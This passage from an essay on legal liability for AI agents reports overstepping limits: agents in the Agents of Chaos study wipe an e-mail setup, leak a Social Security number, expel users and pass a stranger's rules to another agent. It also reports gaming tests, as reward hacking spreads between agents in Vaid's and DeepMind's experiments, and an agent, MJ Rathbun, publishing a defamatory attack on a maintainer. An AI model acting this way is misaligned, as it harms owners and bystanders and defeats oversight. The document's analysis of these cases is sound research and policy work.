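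Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* describes the duties the draft would impose. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It could not sell the data it obtained or use it for advertising. Users could not waive these duties by signing a contract, accepting terms of service or clicking to consent. This ban on waivers would close the loophole that Cheong and colleagues complain about, and the draft would also prohibit the shopping agent that secretly favours retailers who share their revenue.

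The bill would have done little for the stranger at the gym, even if it applied in Australia and to a booking company of that size. The agent took nothing for itself and got Andrew closer to what he wanted. The removal alarmed him, so the agent arguably acted against his reasonable expectations, but that would be a wrong to Andrew, who had gained a place, rather than to the stranger. If he had been delighted, there would have been no such wrong. The ban on foreseeable harm is more promising, but it is part of a duty owed to the user, so a court might well read it as covering only harm to the user.

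A waiting list shows the difficulty because one person can move up only if another leaves or moves down. If everyone on it had an agent that served only its own user, each agent would have a reason to remove the people ahead. Human agents owe loyalty too, but they are personally liable for wrongs they do to others. Cheong and colleagues explain that, under the *Restatement*, an agent who commits fraud is liable to the victim even if the principal authorised it. That liability gives the estate agent a reason to refuse her client. The law cannot give software the same reason, so if it requires software to be loyal, it has to limit that loyalty in some other way.

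Parts of Warner's bill might help. Providers would have to exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep auditable records. Technical standards would let a platform verify an agent's identity and what it had done. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could remove a provider from the register. These measures would make it easier to trace a harmful act and prevent another. However, they are designed for consumers who get their agents from a provider, and Andrew had set up his own.

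The bill also does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority, which other liability bills address. Davis Wright Tremaine lists consumers, sellers, platforms and providers as the parties among whom the loss would have to be divided. The stranger was also a consumer, but of the gym's service rather than the agent's, and had never asked an agent to do anything.

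## Agents that take instructions from several people

A duty of loyalty like the one in Warner's bill works only if an agent can tell its user from everyone else. Only Andrew gave his agent instructions, but an agent that answers e-mail or joins a group chat also receives requests from colleagues, strangers and other agents, and it may act on them. In February 2026, AI researchers deliberately let this happen for two weeks, and *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

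### Six agents and twenty researchers

The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software Andrew had used. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an e-mail account, its own virtual computer and permission to run commands on it. Five had owners among the researchers, and the sixth, Jarvis, had a fictional owner called Danny. The agents also took part in group chats on Discord, a messaging service, where other people and agents could address them.

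Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to make them fail. The study aimed to find out whether certain failures could happen at all, which one clear example can show, and did not measure how often they happened. On the study's website, also called *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira (2026) counts ten cases that exposed a vulnerability and six in which agents behaved safely.

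An agent's configuration files name its owner. But the model receives the owner's words, a stranger's email and a web page as the same kind of text, and it has no reliable way to check who wrote what. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents tended to satisfy whoever had addressed them most urgently, recently or forcefully.

### Three cases and who was harmed

In Case Study 1, Natalie Shapira asked Ash, Chris Wendler's agent, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash let slip that there was a secret, though not what it was, and she asked it to delete the e-mail. It had no tool for deleting e-mails, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole e-mail account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash wiped the e-mail setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone.

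Nobody had consulted Wendler, who had to reinstall the e-mail software. The message Shapira wanted deleted was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The researchers later write that Ash deleted the "entire mail server", which overstates the damage. Still, a business whose agent did this might miss customers' messages for days before anyone noticed.

The researchers name five candidates for blame: Shapira, Ash, Wendler, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model. Ash is an AI agent and cannot answer for anything. Shapira asked for the deletion, but Ash proposed the method, and she could say she expected an agent to offer only what it had the right to do. Wendler did not know about the deletion, but he had not restricted who could give Ash instructions. The researchers suggest blaming OpenClaw's developers for Ash's unrestricted access to its machine, but the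 researchers themselves chose to grant that access. The company that trained the model knew of neither Shapira nor Wendler, but its model gave in to a stranger.

Agency law settles only part of this. Ash had no authority from Wendler to wipe his e-mail setup at someone else's request. Wendler lost out because his agent obeyed an outsider, whereas in the gym case the agent's owner gained and a stranger lost out.

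In Case Study 3, an agent called Jarvis managed Danny's mailbox. A researcher with no right to Danny's e-mails asked for them. Jarvis refused a direct request for Danny's Social Security number, but then handed over a complete e-mail containing both that number and his bank account number. The researcher also obtained a personal secret about somebody else that was in the mailbox.

The person who asked is clearly to blame, since he knew what he was doing. But in a real case he might be impossible to find, and the person whose secret leaked would probably sue Danny for letting an agent manage a mailbox full of other people's private information. Danny, who is also a victim, might in turn blame whoever sold him an agent that could not detect a Social Security number in an e-mail.

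In Case Study 10, a researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to adopt a set of rules for the chat group, which the researcher could keep changing. Ash followed the rules, removing people from the group, including Shapira, and trying to get another agent to shut down. It also passed the rules to Jarvis without being asked.

Anyone thrown out of the group would have seen that Ash was responsible and complained to Wendler, who had not written the rules. If Jarvis had followed the rules and harmed someone, the complaint would have gone to Danny, who had no connection with the researcher. An instruction can pass through two owners' agents without either owner giving it or knowing about it.

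### What staged cases can show

These cases show that an agent with a known owner can harm its owner or others on an outsider's instructions. They do not show how likely this is, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. The study is also a poor basis for comparing models, because Ash appears in half of the sixteen cases. The software was in early development, and the agents had unusually wide permissions.

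The participants were mostly colleagues, and Shapira and Wendler later wrote the paper together. Nobody lost money or sued, so the cases raise questions about responsibility but don't show how owners, strangers or courts would respond to a real loss.

Reconstructing events was difficult even under these conditions. In another case, a researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages. According to the paper, the exchange went on for at least nine days. Shapira's figure on the website is about one hour. The team built the website by having an AI coding agent compare the paper with the logs. The team published both figures even though it had run the experiment and kept the logs, and an injured stranger will find it much harder to establish what happened.

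### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can influence one another, as Ash did by sharing the rules with Jarvis, and the influence is not always bad. In Case Study 16, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, about a researcher's suspicious requests, and they agreed to be more careful. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure how strong such influence can be.

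The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test. For example, if the task is to write a program that adds two numbers, one test might wrongly expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test. An honest agent submits it anyway or reports the fault, while a cheating agent writes a program that returns 5 whenever the inputs are 2 and 2. Every agent's instructions forbade such cheating. In most of the experiments, the agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, often marked "accepted" or "rejected".

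When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in teams whose record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a single sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The gap may exaggerate the effect, because live teammates produced these records and a problem that led one agent to cheat probably led others to cheat too. When Vaid controlled the contents of the record, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used for most of the study, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

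Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid suggests two explanations, which may both be true: agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and the code itself gives them a method they can use even if a reviewer has condemned it.

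Warnings from honest agents worked better, as long as they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. An agent that picks up a shortcut in a shared workspace might therefore use it again in its owner's private business. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so starting again removes most of the effect.

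Cheating spread on only some of the problems. Vaid put one cheating agent into each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

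According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 Google DeepMind agents were working together on 71 open problems when one found a way to exploit the evaluation system. Nobody had planted the exploit. It spread through a shared library and then through messages, although some agents objected. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar spread among OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident, but says the strength of that spread is not yet clear.

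### Why blaming one owner becomes harder

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have stalls at a street fair and share a marquee. Their agents plan the event on an online platform, and each must arrange an inspection of one part of the marquee: the poles, the ropes or the pegs. Ana's agent ticks its box without arranging an inspection, and the platform marks the task "accepted". The other two agents see this and do the same. The wind blows the marquee onto a motorbike belonging to Dana, a stranger, and the repair costs $900.

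Ben and Carla can say that their agents had always behaved well and went wrong only because of Ana's agent. Ana can reply that her agent was responsible only for the poles, and that she had never dealt with the others' agents. Nobody can tell whether one proper inspection would have kept the marquee up.

Ben may have tested his agent carefully, but if he tested it in isolation, Vaid's results suggest that he learned little about how it would behave among other agents. If nobody could have known that such testing was inadequate, that helps Ben, because negligence usually requires a foreseeable risk. This excuse gets weaker as such findings become better known, and a careful owner might now be expected to test an agent alongside other agents or keep it away from shared records.

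### Law made for one principal

Anita Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that it is already out of date to assume one principal directs one agent, because an agent can now pass parts of a task to agents from other companies without any human choosing them. Most legal thinking about AI agents still rests on that assumption. An employer's liability depends on a principal having authorised the work, but an owner may not know which other agents took part. Liability for defective components depends on who assembled the finished product, and here software assembles it during the task.

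Agency law allows several people to appoint one agent together, but they have to agree to it. Shapira and Wendler had not agreed to share Ash, and Ana, Ben and Carla each had their own agent.

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, is more promising. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that tort law has long had ways to divide liability among several people. It lacks a settled method for separating their contributions when the harm arises from a series of interactions between people and AI systems. The main options produce quite different results for Dana. To compare them, suppose a court finds that all three owners were careless to let their agents confirm safety checks unsupervised.

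### Joint liability

Under joint and several liability, Dana can demand the full $900 from any of the three. If she chooses Ben, he can try to recover $300 each from Ana and Carla. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts tend to use this rule when they cannot separate the causes. The rule helps Dana because she does not have to prove which agent did what.

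The rule may be hard on Ben. If Ana has disappeared and Carla has no money, he pays the full $900 for an accident in which his agent copied somebody else's agent. Even a defendant with 1% of the fault may have to pay the full amount. Some US states apply the rule only to a defendant who bears most of the fault. But if the three owners are equally at fault, none of them bears most of it, so Dana can collect only $300 from each owner she finds. The more agents take part, the less likely it is that any one owner will bear most of the fault.

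### Liability of whoever runs the platform

Dana could instead claim the $900 from the company that runs the planning platform. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) compares a group of agents to a firm, which the law holds liable as a single entity so that nobody has to sue individual employees. The platform is the closest thing here to a firm. It is easier to find than three stallholders and probably has the logs. Vaid's results strengthen the case against it, because the platform encouraged the other agents to copy Ana's by accepting a tick without checking for an inspection.

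But a firm chooses and trains its employees, while this platform may have admitted any agent whose owner signed up. Gabison and Xian expect a platform's liability to depend on how much control it exercises. A platform that approves tasks has some control, but one that only carries messages has very little. Agents that deal with one another by e-mail may have no shared platform.

If the platform always pays, Ana, Ben and Carla also have less reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully. Gabison and Xian raise a similar objection to holding only a coordinating agent's side liable, because nobody then has a reason to improve the agents beneath it. The platform could recover the money from the owners under its terms of service, but only if it can work out what each of them owes.

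### Shares by causal contribution

The rule that sounds fairest makes each owner pay for their own part. A court might assign Ana half because her agent started it, so she would owe $450 and the other two would owe $225 each. If Ana cannot be found, Dana loses that $450.

It is also hard to justify those figures. Suppose Ben's agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna and behaves as it did in Vaid's experiment. Out of 100 such agents, 96 cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but 44 would have cheated anyway. Ana's agent therefore made the difference in 52 of the 96 cases, or about 54%, assuming that seeing a cheat never makes an agent more honest. With GPT-4.1 the calculation is

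(86 − 9) ÷ 86 ≈ 0.90

or 90%. Ana's share would depend on which model Ben had chosen, which she had no say in. These rates also come from programming problems and may not apply to marquees.

A court could get better evidence by running Ben's agent again many times, with and without Ana's tick in the record. Nobody can do this with a human witness. The test would work only if somebody had saved the record, the instructions and the exact version of the model. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log whenever one agent hands work to another. The log would state which agent acted, who built it, what it received and what it produced.

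Good logs would not fully settle each person's share of the liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the American Law Institute's rules for dividing liability include as factors the nature of each party's conduct and its causal connection to the harm. How careless Ana was is a matter of judgement, and in the United States a jury often makes that judgement.

Juries may also shift some of the blame to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in invented accidents involving AI, and 36% assigned some of it to the AI system. After the researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the system's user in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. If jurors assigned Dana 10% of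 the fault for parking too close to the marquee, she could recover at most $810. Where the law bars any claim by a victim who was partly at fault, she would get nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This seems the best of these rules for a stranger like Dana, because the owners chose to let their agents work together and can argue about their shares afterwards, using the platform's logs if there are any. Ben could protect himself by using only platforms that verify their members or require them to carry insurance. But the rule does not help Dana if all three owners took reasonable care, and she still has to find at least one of them.

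## An agent whose owner could not be identified

Under joint liability, Dana can recover her $900 if she finds any one of the three stallholders. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, could not find anyone to hold responsible when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking him by name in February 2026. He knew which agent had done it, but its owner was anonymous.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

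Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Part of his work is reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to the project's code, on GitHub. One came from an account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, a hint that the agent ran on OpenClaw, the software Andrew had used to book his gym classes. The agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue".

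Shambaugh closed the request for two reasons, explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every new contribution, because its volunteers have limited time to review code. He had also reserved this problem for beginners. He had spent longer describing it and measuring the possible gain than he would have spent making the change, so that a new programmer could learn how the project works. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

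The agent responded with a link to an article on its own website. It had researched Shambaugh and written about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". That was roughly true, but the agent invented other details. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article rather than his account of the dispute. The agent later published an apology but left the article up.

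The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the piece and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with and the publication had a reputation to repair. Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun's owner.

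### The owner's account

The owner came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh reproduces much of the statement, which describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The owner had told it to find faults in other people's projects, propose corrections, respond to comments and blog about its work. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the owner's personal data. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

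Giving an agent its own machine and accounts is good security practice because it limits the damage the agent can do to its owner. But it did not limit what this agent could publish about other people, and it made the owner harder to trace.

The owner's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner wrote only "you should act more professional".

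These messages make ignorance a poor excuse. By telling the agent not to ask, the owner chose not to know what it would say. By the time of the message about professionalism, the owner also knew something had gone wrong and controlled the machine the agent ran on. Yet the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the owner has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the owner's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh suspects the owner was too curious about the experiment to stop it.

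The owner could have switched the agent off, but a comment from the agent's GitHub account argued that an owner cannot discipline an agent as an employer disciplines an employee, and can do little more than add a line to its instructions.

### A file called SOUL.md

OpenClaw keeps a description of each agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent rereads at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down", and to champion free speech. "The Only Real Rule" in the file was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

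Shambaugh found the file remarkably ordinary. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training, and this file didn't contain one. He thinks the attack followed naturally from the character the file described. The agent also arguably broke the only real rule it had.

It is unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's default version of it invites the agent to revise its own description as it learns, and the owner could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there.

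### Three explanations

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instructions or approval. His best evidence is a record of its activity on GitHub, which shows it working day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that period. The agent did its research and wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could. The posts read like AI text, whereas the owner's statement contains spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll.

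Within that 75%, either the owner wrote a combative file or the agent edited its own file to be more combative. Mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, but other lines read like a language model's writing. Shambaugh's best guess is a mixture of the two.

Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the owner ordered the article or expected it and approved. Nobody can verify the owner's statement, and the published file may be made up. The owner could have sent the agent a message at any point in the 59 hours, perhaps to get attention or cause trouble. Money may also have been a motive, since somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, though he thinks outsiders probably did this.

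The remaining 5% is the probability that a human only pretended to be an agent and wrote the article personally or with a chatbot. No agent was known to have made such an attack before, and researchers at Tsinghua University had estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The activity record is valuable because it doesn't depend on the owner's word, but it doesn't rule out a human order. Shambaugh acknowledged in an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the article took up only one or two of the 59 hours, so somebody could have steered the agent for just that long. The writing style doesn't rule out a human order either, because a model would have produced the same sort of text on request.

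Shambaugh argues that whether the owner ordered the article matters little to the rest of us, since harassment has become easy and hard to trace in either case. It would matter a great deal in a lawsuit against the owner. An owner who ordered the article attacked Shambaugh deliberately, while one who left a combative agent unsupervised was at most careless. A court would need the messages between the owner and the agent to tell which happened. The owner may be the only person who has them all, having taken care that no single AI company did.

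### What the victim could do

Because Shambaugh didn't know who owned the agent, he could only defend himself and ask for help. On the day of the attack, he drafted his own version of events, asked readers to help analyse the agent's activity, and invited the owner to come forward, anonymously if necessary. He later asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public record. The account has since become inactive.

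He was also unusually well prepared, and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house, and he had already had his personal details removed from data brokers' databases.

He could not make the owner answer questions. He told Weiss that finding the owner would take a subpoena to GitHub for an e-mail address, then another to Google, and perhaps more. He had found some clues to the owner's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

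A lawsuit might have failed anyway. His posts call the article defamatory, but he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous. He thought that its false statements did not seriously harm his reputation and that some of its harmful statements were technically true. American courts usually want some sign that a claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker, so a weak claim might not even have got him the owner's name. He still had good reasons to want the name, apart from damages, because a known owner would have been under pressure to explain the article and take it down.

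Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable and liable, with platforms required to enforce them. Several scholars have tried to work out what such rules might look like.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity an agent might have. It has a "thin" identity if others can connect its actions to a human principal. Banks already have to identify their customers in a similar way, so that investigators can trace laundered money to a person. An agent has a "thick" identity if others can single it out as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own.

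The paper's opening example is set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their slow home internet, and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because it has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Finding out who ran that agent is a problem of thin identity, while deciding whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen is a problem of thick identity.

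Arbel and colleagues argue that the second problem needs solving even if humans are going to pay, because holding humans liable will often not be enough. If a Walmart employee murders people, the law punishes the employee, because the company usually had no way of knowing it would happen. An agent's owner may likewise take every reasonable care and still not foresee what the agent will do. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to give the agent itself a reason to behave.

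Penalizing an AI agent works only if the penalty reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair of twins, depending on whether each copy pursues its own success or a shared goal.

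MJ Rathbun had no thin identity but had the beginnings of a thick one, with a name, a website and a fairly consistent character. That thick identity could easily have ended. Shambaugh told Weiss that the agent would be a completely different entity if the owner changed its core personality, which the owner could do by editing a text file.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose to provide both kinds of identity with a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. Like other companies, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. In outline:

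1. A human registers the company and discloses who owns it. The registry gives the company a number and records a public key, a code that anyone can use to check its digital signature.
2. The owner gives an AI manager the matching private key, a secret code with which it can sign for the company.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One agent may look at network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
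4. A bank or shop checks the agent's credentials against the registry before dealing with it. If the agent tries to exceed its limit, the transaction fails, much as a card payment does. Web browsers already verify websites in a similar way, billions of times a day.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the private key, the company and its owner.

Anything an agent did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act, so the company could not argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. This would avoid the problem that arose under agency law with Andrew's assistant.

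The company's money is supposed to create the thick identity. An agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and each time the company pays damages, it has less money to buy that power. An AI manager that takes this into account will give full control only to agents that share its goals. For example, a copy of Claude instructed to book a flight to Istanbul should not give the private key to a copy instructed to book one to Copenhagen, but could safely let that copy reserve a car to the airport. Companies whose managers get this wrong will waste their money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, even if nobody outside knows how many copies they contain.

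This half of the proposal is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. But a model that responds to a penalty in a simulation may not check for one while writing a blog post. An agent with a short task may also finish it long before anyone sues. Thin identity would be useful even if agents ignored every penalty, because a register would still lead victims to an owner.

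### What owners would risk

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, the normal rule for companies. Suppose an owner puts $5,000 into an A-corp and its agent causes $20,000 of damage. If the company still has all its money and no other debts, the victim receives $5,000 and bears the remaining $15,000. The owner loses the investment but keeps their house and savings.

As an exception, courts can make owners pay a company's debts ("pierce the veil") if the company had far too little money for what it did, if the owners mixed its money with their own, or if it was a cover for fraud. Owners would also be liable for harm they had ordered and for their own negligence in creating a harmful system. MJ Rathbun's owner might therefore have faced a personal claim over the instruction not to ask, even with an A-corp in between. Arbel and colleagues want courts to use these exceptions readily because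 new agents and companies are so easy to create.

The victim would also have to collect the company's money before it was paid out or spent. The owner could withdraw it as dividends, and Arbel and colleagues expect that AI managers might let the agents working for them spend some of it on their own projects, in place of wages. Creditors can legally recover certain payments made to escape a debt, but they may have to sue again to do so. None of this would help if the company had almost no assets from the start, unless the law also required it to hold assets or insurance.

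Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for protecting owners in this way. It would encourage people to register their agents, and making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented has no deterrent value. The first reason is sensible, but the second is incomplete. An owner who has to pay for all the harm an agent causes may decide that a social experiment is not worth the risk, which also prevents harm.

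### Owners who die or hide

An A-corp still needs a human owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, doubt that the law can count on finding one. They describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. Other owners may hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. Governments could not solve these cases by requiring every agent to have a human sponsor, because there would be nobody to find. A sponsor who is found may argue that they could not have foreseen or controlled what the agent did.

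Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, base their solution on maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind other companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. A court can have the ship arrested in port and, if the owner does not come to defend it and pay, sell the ship or its cargo to satisfy the claim. This does not require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Similarly, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money, shut down its software or revoke the registration it needs to do business legally.

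To make this possible, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent might own property and be liable for damages without being able to vote. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 to settle a long dispute over its governance, but the river did not gain all the rights of a New Zealander.

One weakness of the comparison with ships is that a ship is valuable and cannot be copied, so an owner who wants it back has to come to court. If MJ Rathbun had been arrested like a ship, the court would have held a virtual machine and some text files, which the owner could have replaced in an afternoon. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. They suggest recording each agent's ancestry, or refusing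 to register a new agent unless established ones vouch for it. These measures would be most useful against an agent with money and a long record of reliable business, because it would have something to lose by starting again.

An owner who has died poses an easier problem than one who is hiding. If the agent belonged to an A-corp, the owner's shares would presumably pass to their heirs, and the company would stay on the register with its debts. But an owner who wants to hide will not register the agent.

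### "It wasn't me"

Critics of legal personhood for agents fear that it would give humans an excuse. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, calls this "responsibility laundering". If the law treats an agent as a person, its principals can say that the agent did it, and its harms become "everyone's problem but nobody's fault". MJ Rathbun's owner came close to making this excuse even without legal personhood for agents, writing "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to publish the attack.

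Arbel and colleagues have a fairly good reply. Their company always has a disclosed owner, who loses at least the investment and can lose more if a court pierces the veil, whereas the owner of an unregistered agent may lose nothing. Schiavi's objection still applies to any damage beyond the company's assets, since limited liability lets a careful owner blame the company.

Leibo and colleagues respond to a different fear, that any recognition of AI agents would end in full equality with humans. Their answer, that the bundle can be partial and vary by context, does not deal with laundering. Elsewhere, though, they say that a registration system could also be used to pursue the human operator, if one can be found. If the agent's liability were always added to its owner's, the owner would have less to gain by blaming the agent. Courts and victims might still settle for whichever defendant was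 easiest to find.

Schiavi proposes an alternative to personhood. Every agent would have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who sets out what the agent may do, to whom and with what data. That person could stop the agent at any time and would remain answerable even if it went beyond its limits. This is simpler than an A-corp and gives the victim somebody to question. But a named person can die, and someone who wants to use an agent to harass a stranger is unlikely to name themselves publicly.

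The US states of Idaho and Utah have sided with the critics by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and Schiavi reports that states are drafting more. These laws prevent anyone from naming the agent as the culprit in court, but they don't reveal who owns it. Depending on their wording, they might not prevent A-corps either, because the legal person would be the company, not the software that runs it. Ordinary company law could be a greater obstacle, since Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that govern themselves through software.

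### The costs of compulsory identification

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer registered agents, because they will want someone to sue if a deal goes wrong, but they do not think this will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, and neither did Shambaugh with the agent he encountered. Some agents will present false credentials, and some of the people they deal with will also want secrecy or prefer not to ask. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and would require businesses and platforms to check for it. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

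The duty to check is essential because, in law, an A-corp acts only when an agent presents its certificate. This rule suits payments and contracts, but an agent does not need a certificate to insult someone on a blog. Unless the website demanded one, the owner could say that the company had done nothing.

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. People have good reasons to act anonymously online, such as reporting an employer's wrongdoing or criticising a government, and some will want an agent's help. Arbel and colleagues compare their system to a credit card, which lets a shop confirm that a payment is valid while the bank keeps the cardholder's details private until the law requires it to release them. But they also say that A-corps would "publicly tie AI actions to known humans", and that changes of ownership would have to be on public record. If anyone can look up the owner,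 the system doesn't protect privacy as a credit card does.

A sealed register seems better. Shambaugh's fear of a witch hunt was reasonable, and an angry crowd with the owner's address might have done more harm than the article. But a victim would have to persuade a court to open the register, and someone with as weak a libel claim as Shambaugh's might fail. A registrar could reduce this problem by forwarding complaints to the owner without revealing the owner's name, so the owner could not claim to be unaware of them.

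Registration would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A student who wants an agent to correct errors in free software would have to set up a company and put money into it. Arbel and colleagues count on these costs to discourage people from creating a new A-corp for every agent, but the costs would also discourage the student. They mention a lighter version that would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and areas like driving where agents inevitably meet strangers. MJ Rathbun, which wrote code and a blog, would probably have been exempt.

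Dishonest owners would have several ways around the rules. The simplest is to let the agent use an ordinary human account, because Arbel and colleagues would impose no new checks on people acting for themselves. A platform would then have to work out which of its users were agents. MJ Rathbun identified itself as one on its website, and Shambaugh thinks he was lucky that it did. If platforms asked everyone to prove that they are human, people who have never used an agent would lose privacy too. Leibo and colleagues warn of a market in which poor people sell their proof of humanity to AI agents. They suggest making such credentials impossible to transfer, but someone could still rent out an account and do the identity checks in person whenever the platform asked.

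Agents on private machines are the hardest to identify. Leibo and colleagues would have the companies behind the large models refuse to serve any agent without valid credentials. This might have caught MJ Rathbun if its owner was renting one of those companies' models over the internet. It would not catch an agent running on a downloaded model, and Shambaugh points out that such models are already widespread on personal computers. OpenClaw is open-source too, so no company can withdraw it from a user who breaks the rules. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of an OpenAI model that members of the public have stripped of most of its safeguards, and nobody could rely on that model to identify itself.

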